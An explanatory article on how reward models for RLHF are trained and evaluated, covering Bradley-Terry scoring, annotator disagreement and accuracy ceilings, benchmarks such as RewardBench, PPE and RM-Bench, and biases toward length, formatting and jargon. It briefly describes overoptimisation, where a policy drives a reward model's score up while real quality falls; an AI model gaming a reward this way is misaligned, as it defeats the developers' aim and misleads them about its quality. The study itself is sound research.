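# Why evaluating reward models for RLHF differs from evaluating general language model capabilities

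## What a reward model does and what a test of one must measure

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should track how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit the reward model to human comparisons of answers and then train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

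Chess has a built-in reward, winning the game, but most uses of a language model have none. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process without a given reward. The state is the text so far, and each action adds the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers have to construct the reward from data. Mathematics and programming come closest to having a built-in reward, because a program can compare a final answer with the known answer or run the code, but no program can check a letter of condolence in these ways.

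RLHF is now one of several methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction fine-tuning, where a model imitates sample answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the results. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers therefore use reward models mainly where they have no answer key, which makes these models awkward to test.

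For a long time, few people tried to evaluate reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, remarked that developers evaluated their policies extensively but gave reward models far less attention. Whether ordinary language model tests could fill that gap depends on what a reward model does in training.

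### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what the user wanted. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

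Then came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 of them. Each is a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". To build the reward model, the researchers took a copy of the fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that picks the next token, and had the network output a single number instead. They fitted it to the preference pairs. (Shuffling all the pairs together made the model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from one ranking overlap so heavily. They got round this by processing every pair from a prompt at once.)

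In the last step, the policy answered a third set of about 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. People had ranked answers earlier and would compare the finished models at the end, but during this training only the reward model scored the answers. This worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

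The algorithm that turned scores into changes in the policy was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It makes answers more likely when they score better than expected, and it limits how far any one update can move the policy. Developers also restrain the total movement with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. Training then seeks the policy that maximises

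average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a number that the developers choose. In practice they subtract β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) from the score of each answer. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy has become 150 times as likely to give loses about half a point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty, which holds the policy back from a higher score, keeps it near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The standard recipe thus already includes a precaution against faults in the reward model.

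There are other ways to use preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the preference pairs and needs no separate reward model, although the ratio between the policy's new and old probabilities for an answer works as an implicit one. Best-of-N sampling involves no training. It draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

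### From scores to probabilities

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, with choices, which people actually make. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

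where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes it towards 0 or 1.

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the reward model in effect predicts that people will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82% of the time. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are about 4.5 to 1.

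Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. The loss on one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and the developers minimise its average over the data. If the person in the example did choose A, the loss is about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is about 1.70. The force with which a pair pushes on the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the choice nobody made, so the surprising label pushes with 0.82 and the expected one with only 0.18. When 82 people in 100 choose A, these pushes balance at a gap of exactly 1.5.

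The gap between two answers' scores therefore measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If everyone slightly prefers answer A, fitting the model will still push the scores far apart.

Giving each answer a single score also assumes that preferences are consistent across comparisons. If A scores 1.5 above B and B scores 1.0 above C, then A must score 2.5 above C, and people should choose A over C about 92% of the time. If they tend to choose C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that such scores exist exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. It adds that practitioners fit the model whether or not this condition holds.

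### Why no single score means "good"

Only the difference between two scores appears in the probability and in the loss. Add 10 to both scores in the example, giving 12.0 and 10.5, and the probability is still 0.82. The same goes for any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

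Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well it fits the preference data, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Say a reward model gives 2.0 to an answer about tax law and 0.5 to a poem. A second model, identical except that it adds 3 to every score for the poetry prompt, puts the poem ahead, 3.5 to 2.0, and fits the data equally well. The data can't show which model has the right levels. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, but that fixes one constant for the whole model and leaves the relative levels of different prompts unchanged.

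The policy is indifferent to these constants too, as Rafailov and colleagues show. The best policy under the KL penalty has the form

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. A constant c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), and drops out. For RLHF, then, the missing level does no harm in principle.

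A reward model's score of 2.0 does not, on its own, mean that an answer is good or probably correct. Developers who want to block every answer below some threshold, or to pass hard questions to a stronger model, need a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

In practice, score levels are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, each with a human rating for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used the raw scores of six reward models to select the top 30 percent of the whole pool under each model. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Three of the six models were trained only on preference pairs, so their scores carried some information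 across prompts even though the loss did not require it.

The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, so a test that compares answers only within a prompt would have given the same results as before. Yet the ratings of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In a separate experiment, they trained small reward models in several ways. The one that ranked answers within a prompt most accurately (76.1 percent of pairs in the correct order, against 75.3) selected a set rated about 0.12 points lower. The differences are modest, but even with no policy to train, which reward model is better depends on what the developer wants to use it for.

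### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number for a prompt and an answer. It takes little compute to run but doesn't explain its scores. A generative reward model can still write, so it produces a written judgement, often with its reasoning, and then a score or verdict. Some designs skip the text and calculate the score from the probabilities of particular tokens, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

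Developers can also give a general-purpose language model instructions and two answers, and ask which is better. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, but they disagree on how to classify it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats such judges as a separate family because they have not been trained for the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts them as the most common kind of generative reward model, and Lambert uses "LLM-as-a-judge" and "generative reward model" as synonyms. Separating judges by whether they were trained for the task seems more useful, because the user of a general-purpose judge can change only the prompt, not the model's existing abilities and tendencies.

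The algebra in the previous section does not apply to every reward model. A judge that picks the better of two answers returns no score. One that rates answers from 1 to 10 is meant to use the same scale for every prompt, but this needs to be checked. Some scalar models also produce scores that have the same meaning across prompts. For example, developers train an outcome reward model on solutions marked right or wrong, and its output estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

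### Beside a capability benchmark

A capability benchmark measures what a language model can do itself. It consists of a set of tasks, a way to check the answers, and an average score. In GSM8K, a typical benchmark of grade-school math problems, the model writes out a solution and a program compares the final number with an answer key. The score is the share of problems the model got right. Programming benchmarks run tests on the model's code instead of using an answer key.

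This design favours tasks that are easy to mark. Ouyang and colleagues complained in 2022 that public datasets leaned towards classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. When they trained a version of GPT-3 on each of two large collections of such public tasks, their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 78 and 79 percent of comparisons.

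A reward model test resembles a capability benchmark in format. It usually consists of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and reports ranking accuracy, the share of items on which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Capability benchmarks might even be able to replace such tests, because a reward model starts out as a copy of a language model, and a model that can solve a problem should be better at recognising a correct solution. Whether they can depends on four questions.

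One difference is what counts as correct. A GSM8K problem has the same answer whoever marks it, but the label on a preference pair records one person's choice, and another person might have chosen differently. RewardBench draws many of its pairs from cases where the label has a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement. It is unclear whether a test built this way can also cover the preferences for which developers wanted a reward model.

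A mathematics benchmark needs a fair sample of problems, but a test of a reward model needs answers to score as well as prompts. In RLHF, the answers a reward model scores come from a policy that changes during training, so accuracy on answers that other models wrote earlier may not carry over to the ones this policy will write.

Errors in a reward model may also have different effects from errors on a capability benchmark. On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, each mistake lowers the result by a tenth of a percentage point. In best-of-N sampling, one bad answer is chosen over all the good ones if its score is inflated enough. A mistake on answers that the policy never gives may have no effect. Two reward models with the same number of errors may therefore not be equally good to train against.

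Finally, a GSM8K score describes the language model that took the test, but a reward model is used to train another model, the policy, so the outcome may not depend on the reward model alone. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training setup, and that results are worse when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. If that holds widely, a ranking that gives each reward model one number and leaves out the policy may tell a developer little about which one to use.

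## What counts as correct when people disagree

A preference label records one person's choice, so a reward model can be marked wrong for giving a higher score to the response another person would have chosen. How much this distorts a test depends on how often people disagree and why.

### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT (2022) gave an early measurement of agreement: the contractors who labelled its training data, all of whom had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired a second, unscreened group to test whether its results held for people who had supplied none of the training data. This group agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, so screening doesn't guarantee more agreement.

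Newer datasets let annotators do more than pick one answer, which makes agreement figures harder to compare. MultiPref contains 10,461 preference pairs with four annotations each. Two of the four come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed the annotations and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of pairs. This includes pairs where one expert preferred an answer and the other called a tie, so the figure is not comparable to the 50 percent expected from random choices between two answers.

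Other researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept to their usual mix of labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Preference datasets often use a weighted version, which penalizes a disagreement between "A is much better" and "B is much better" more than one between "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better".

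Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs, which would be remarkable agreement. But they had collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three lay too far apart. The 0.890 describes what was left. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to an earlier dataset in the same series, HelpSteer2, and put the discarded disagreements back in. Their weighted kappa was 0.389, and for MultiPref it was 0.268. (The comparison is rough, since HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer separately instead of comparing the two.)

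Kappa values can't be compared directly with percentage agreement, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. When two options are equally common, 73 percent agreement corresponds to an unweighted kappa of 0.46. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking test materials agreed on 99.5 percent of 200 judgments but had a kappa of 0.000. This happens when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other uses a different label once, because chance agreement is then also 99.5 percent.

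### The ceiling that disagreement puts on accuracy

When people disagree, no reward model can agree with all of them, and the rate at which they agree with one another determines how often a model can match their labels. Suppose each preference pair in a test has one fresh label from a rater drawn at random from a pool, and ties are impossible. Let p be the share of the pool that picks the more popular of the two answers, so p is at least one half. A reward model does best by always scoring the more popular answer higher, and it then matches the label with probability p. Two randomly drawn raters pick the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)².

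The algebra is easier with d = 2p − 1, the popular answer's lead, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. For a single pair,

chance that two raters agree = (1 + d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Now average over all the pairs in the test, writing A for the agreement rate and M for the highest accuracy that any reward model could reach. The average of d² is 2A − 1, and the average of d is 2M − 1. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so M is at least A. And since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, 2M − 1 is at most √(2A − 1). Therefore

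A ≤ M ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.73, roughly the rate among InstructGPT's training contractors, the ceiling lies somewhere between 73 and 84 percent.

The upper end applies when every pair is equally contested. If 84 of 100 raters prefer the same response in each pair, two raters agree 73 percent of the time, and a perfect reward model scores 84 percent. The model can exceed the raters' agreement rate because it can match the majority on every pair, while each rater is sometimes in the minority. The lower end applies when raters are unanimous on 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent. Two raters still agree 73 percent of the time (0.46 + 0.54/2), but no reward model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs, so the best possible score is also 73 percent.

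InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors in the groups that supplied their training data, and 69.6 percent of those made by a group left out of training. The first figure is almost exactly the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. A better reward model might have gained another 11 points or nothing, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

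The ceiling also depends on how the tester makes the labels. *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen annotation per pair but tests against the majority vote of all four. A majority vote is easier to predict than a single annotation when a pair has a clear favourite. In the equally contested case above, using the majority of three raters raises the ceiling from 84 to 93 percent. In the other case it stays at 73 percent, because a majority vote on an evenly split pair is still a coin toss. A tester who discards the pairs on which people disagree can bring the ceiling close to 100 percent without resolving any of the disagreements.

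### Reading a score on human votes

These limits matter for Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Half of the benchmark consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. PPE includes 16,038 of these votes, from 6,120 people, on answers by 20 models. Its ranking accuracy excludes ties.

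An ensemble of LLM judges got the best result, matching 68.6 percent of the votes. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6 percent, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched 56.6 percent. Picking the longer answer matched 59.8 percent.

The ensemble's 68.6 percent on PPE has to be judged against the highest score possible when voters disagree, whereas on a mathematics test it would mean that nearly a third of the answers were wrong. PPE has only one vote on each pair, so nobody can calculate from it how often the voters would agree. If they agreed 73 percent of the time, the ensemble would have captured between 55 and 81 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. They may well agree less, since they are untrained strangers with their own purposes. If they agreed 57 percent of the time, the highest possible score could be 68.6 percent, in which case no model could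 do better than the ensemble.

This problem affects comparisons between reward models less than the scores themselves, because the same ceiling applies to every model. But accuracy on single votes is still an incomplete measure. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model's judgments to rank the 20 chatbots, and compared the result with the voters' ranking. The ensemble's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the voters'. The correlation was 0.95 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which came last on single votes, and 0.34 for the rule that picks the longer answer. Random errors cancel over thousands of votes, so a model that often gets individual choices wrong can still identify which chatbots people like.

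### Noise or a real difference

Two people may disagree because neither has a firm preference, or because each has a firm preference that the other doesn't share. A single vote from each can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people twice can. Let W be the rate at which people repeat their own choice when they see the same pair again, and let A be the rate at which different people agree. If people all had the same underlying preferences, W would equal A. Otherwise W is larger. A person's lean on a pair is their probability of picking the first response minus their probability of picking the second, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If repeated judgments are independent, W − A is half the variance in lean between people, averaged over the pairs.

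Researchers rarely collect repeat judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small set. Its participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first said "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had said "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies.

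People are quite inconsistent, at least on this task, but that doesn't show that disagreement in preference data is mostly noise. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so they must repeat their own choices at least that often, and perhaps much more often, though nobody measured this.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects real differences in preference. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, annotators split between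 a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. In other pairs, the disagreement came from layout, literary taste or an ambiguous request. When two models were told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one described itself as a robust and scalable database and the other printed a command prompt. Factual errors and garbled output played a part in only 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample.

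This is good evidence that disagreement often has an intelligible reason, but weaker evidence that the reason was each annotator's settled view, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask anyone to judge twice. Someone torn between a long answer and a short one may choose differently the second time. When the researchers independently labelled the causes of the same disagreements, they agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

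Another way to look for real differences is to compare groups of annotators. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs, but chance could produce that many reversals. If all four annotators came from one population with a 73 percent agreement rate, and nobody called a tie, the two groups would choose opposite winners on between 7 and 11 percent of such pairs. Jha's experiment with LLM judges is stronger evidence that the groups differ. Three judges each agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which shouldn't happen if the two groups were interchangeable. The same reward model's score can therefore shift by several points depending on whether the tester hires experts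 or crowdworkers.

### One score for people who want different things

More careful labelling reduces noise, but it doesn't help with lasting differences in what people prefer, because a standard reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not who is asking. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one.

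Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the secular reply, and each of them is certain about it. A reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly will score the secular reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This small gap accurately describes the population. But if a policy is trained against that reward model with a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the secular reply by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A policy that initially gave both replies equally often would then give the secular one 98 percent of the time, and the 40 people who wanted the other reply would almost never get it.

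A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. With β at 1, the policy gives the secular reply 60 percent of the time regardless of who is asking, so only 52 percent of people get the kind of reply they wanted. Always giving the secular reply would satisfy 60 percent, which is the most that any score based only on the prompt and the answer can achieve. A reward model that also took information about the user as input could satisfy everyone.

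Differences of this kind seem to be common. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. Every country had many people on each side. The 21 language models they tested leaned heavily one way. When they sampled four answers from a model, an answer reflecting traditional values appeared in only 15 percent of the sets on average. Annotators who see four secular replies cannot show that they wanted a religious one. Any disagreement they record will be about something else, which may partly explain why length and layout are so prominent in the findings of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. A high agreement rate can also result from answers that don't differ on the things people disagree about.

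In practice, reward models are worse at representing disagreement than the 60–40 example assumes. Developers often reduce several annotations to a majority or an average before training, so a divided vote can look like a clear win. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings. On average, it scored two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every annotation separately didn't fix this. They had more success with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, where a wide spread marks the answer as divisive. These models were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers must still decide whose preference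 the policy should follow on the divisive pairs.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a reward model performs without knowing the user. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of about five things that user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, following instructions to satisfy the list in the chosen answer and avoid it in the rejected one. Human annotators rated how well each answer met the user's wishes on a scale from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

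The best model on the benchmark was Gemini-3-Flash, which picked the chosen answer 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject, though it may have had an advantage in judging answers it had written. The best scalar reward model on average, internlm2-7b-reward, scored between 66 and 75 percent. None of the models in these tests saw anything about the user. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's list and history, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 percent. The labels are thus highly consistent, and the models scored lower in the original tests because they lacked information about the user.

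The reward models did better than 50 percent without information about the user partly because, as Ma and colleagues point out, personal wishes overlap with general good sense. Someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would consider useful. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, despite the researchers' claim that the two differ only in the personal part. They averaged 4.3 to 4.6 on helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" could identify the chosen answer in 61 to 65 percent of cases, not far behind several of the reward models. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much a reward model needs to know about the user.

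It also leaves out direct conflict between users. Each question has one user, and the rejected answer is written to disappoint that user, not to please a different one. Supplying information about the user is also difficult. Adding a user's past posts to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of the user's likely wishes, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it.

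### Votes or checkable answers

Some designers of reward model tests still use human votes despite disagreement, arguing that a reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer. Frick and colleagues defend their Arena votes this way. They add that votes from thousands of people keep a test from reflecting one person's taste, and that new votes can replace old ones as chatbots change. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that people's opinions are the only evidence of whether a story has a good plot or the right pace, because no program can verify either.

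People can disagree because some of them are wrong, not only because their preferences differ. A voter may prefer a fluent answer because they missed an error in it, and a reward model that matched every vote would reward such errors. More votes don't help if most voters miss the same error. This is a serious problem when an answer can be factually wrong, but much less so for open-ended writing and brainstorming. If most readers find a letter of condolence comforting, it is hard to see what they could be overlooking.

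The alternative is to test only on problems whose answers a program can check. PPE's other half does this with mathematics, coding and similar problems, on the assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. The labels don't depend on which annotators were hired, and the highest achievable accuracy is close to 100 percent.

But such a test doesn't measure how well a reward model chooses between two correct answers, and much of what RLHF teaches concerns that choice. Doing well on correctness tests doesn't ensure doing well at predicting human preferences. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came second among the reward models on PPE's correctness problems, yet it matched only 59.1 percent of the human votes, slightly fewer than the rule that picks the longer answer. Correctness tests are still worth running, because a reward model that scores broken code above working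 code is faulty whatever its users' tastes, and a test with reliable labels will expose the fault. But a high score on such a test shouldn't be treated as evidence that the reward model can judge a story.

When there is no fact to check, collecting more votes on each pair would improve the evaluation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have released a dataset with choices from at least ten people on each of 2,582 sets of answers. With that many votes, a tester can estimate how contested each choice is, and so the highest accuracy a reward model could be expected to reach. The tester can also check whether the model's predicted probabilities match how people voted. If people split 6 to 4, a model should give the favourite about a 60 percent chance, but ranking accuracy scores it no higher than a model that gives the favourite 95 percent.

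## Scores that follow length, style and flattery

A reward model can agree with most human votes by relying on features other than quality. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so always picking the longer one matches human votes more often than chance, as it did on PPE. Reward models can learn shortcuts like this while also learning to judge quality. A feature of an answer is spurious if changing it changes the score but not the quality. Researchers have found spurious effects on reward model scores from length, formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and rewording that keeps the meaning.

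### A score with a style bonus

Suppose that a reward model's score has two parts:

score = quality + style bonus

A correct answer has a quality of 2.0, and a wrong answer to the same question has 1.5. The bonus is 0 for a short plain answer, 0.8 for a detailed one, and 1.5 for a detailed one with headings and bold text. The table gives the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's.

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, formatted |
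|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: short | +0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer: detailed | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Correct answer: detailed, formatted | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

When both answers have the same style, the bonuses cancel and the correct answer scores 0.5 higher. Its lead grows when its style earns the larger bonus. In the three cells at the top right, the wrong answer's style earns the larger bonus, and the wrong answer scores higher every time. The model gets six of the nine comparisons right, but a reader can't tell from the 67 percent accuracy that the style bonus caused all three mistakes.

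A style bias causes the most errors when the two answers are close in quality. If the wrong answer had a quality of 0.4, it would trail the correct one by 1.6, more than any difference in style could make up, and the correct answer would score higher in all nine cells.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this grid, with more than 1,300 prompts covering factual questions, mathematics, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected answer, so a reward model couldn't pick the better one just by recognising a stronger language model's style. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the error.

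The errors are often subtle. One coding problem requires a function that rounds 14.5 to 15. The rejected solution calls Python's built-in `round`, which returns 14, and includes a false comment that `round` handles such cases correctly.

GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a second version, then summarise that version to make a short third one. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons where the styles match. Easy accuracy is the average over those where the correct answer has the richer style, and hard accuracy is the average over those where the wrong answer has it.

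Liu and colleagues give an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored sentences about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and only 0.01 less to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" instead. Adding an empty closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, from 4.47 to 4.66.

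They tested nearly 40 reward models, all available by October 2024. These four are among the 20 with the highest averages, and guessing would score 50 percent in every column:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
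| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Thirteen of those 20 scored below 50 percent on the hard comparisons, which is worse than random guessing. Skywork's model had the best overall average but scored only 28.4 percent on the hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7 percent in code. The last two rows show that models with similar averages can have opposite biases. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR differ by a tenth of a point overall, but the first favours long, formatted answers and the second favours short, plain ones.

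The styles don't match perfectly even in the "normal" cells. In the factual questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a model that favors longer answers is at a disadvantage there too. Part of the problem is also that reward models measure quality weakly. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately to keep the two apart, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones only in the safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and where a model barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, even a small style bonus decides the ranking.

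### How the bonus gets in

Some of it comes from the raters. If they like lists, a reward model that fits their choices will give lists a higher score.

A reward model can also give a bonus to a feature that raters don't care about, because the feature tends to accompany things they do care about. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that length correlates with the preferred label in preference datasets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for such patterns in 2,500 preference pairs from a Skywork collection that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

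The Bradley-Terry loss turns these percentages into score bonuses. A reward model that could detect only lists would fit the first group of pairs best by adding ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of any answer with a list. For jargon, the bonus would be about 0.18. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would only need to add the effect of lists themselves. Actual reward models fall somewhere between, because lists still help predict the preferred answer when the model can't distinguish the answers by quality, and training therefore rewards using them.

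The third source is the pretrained language model that developers turn into a reward model. To study it, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave a reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

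The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. It used word lists that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "friends"). When the question was positive, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The original language models, which had not been trained on the reward models' data, showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

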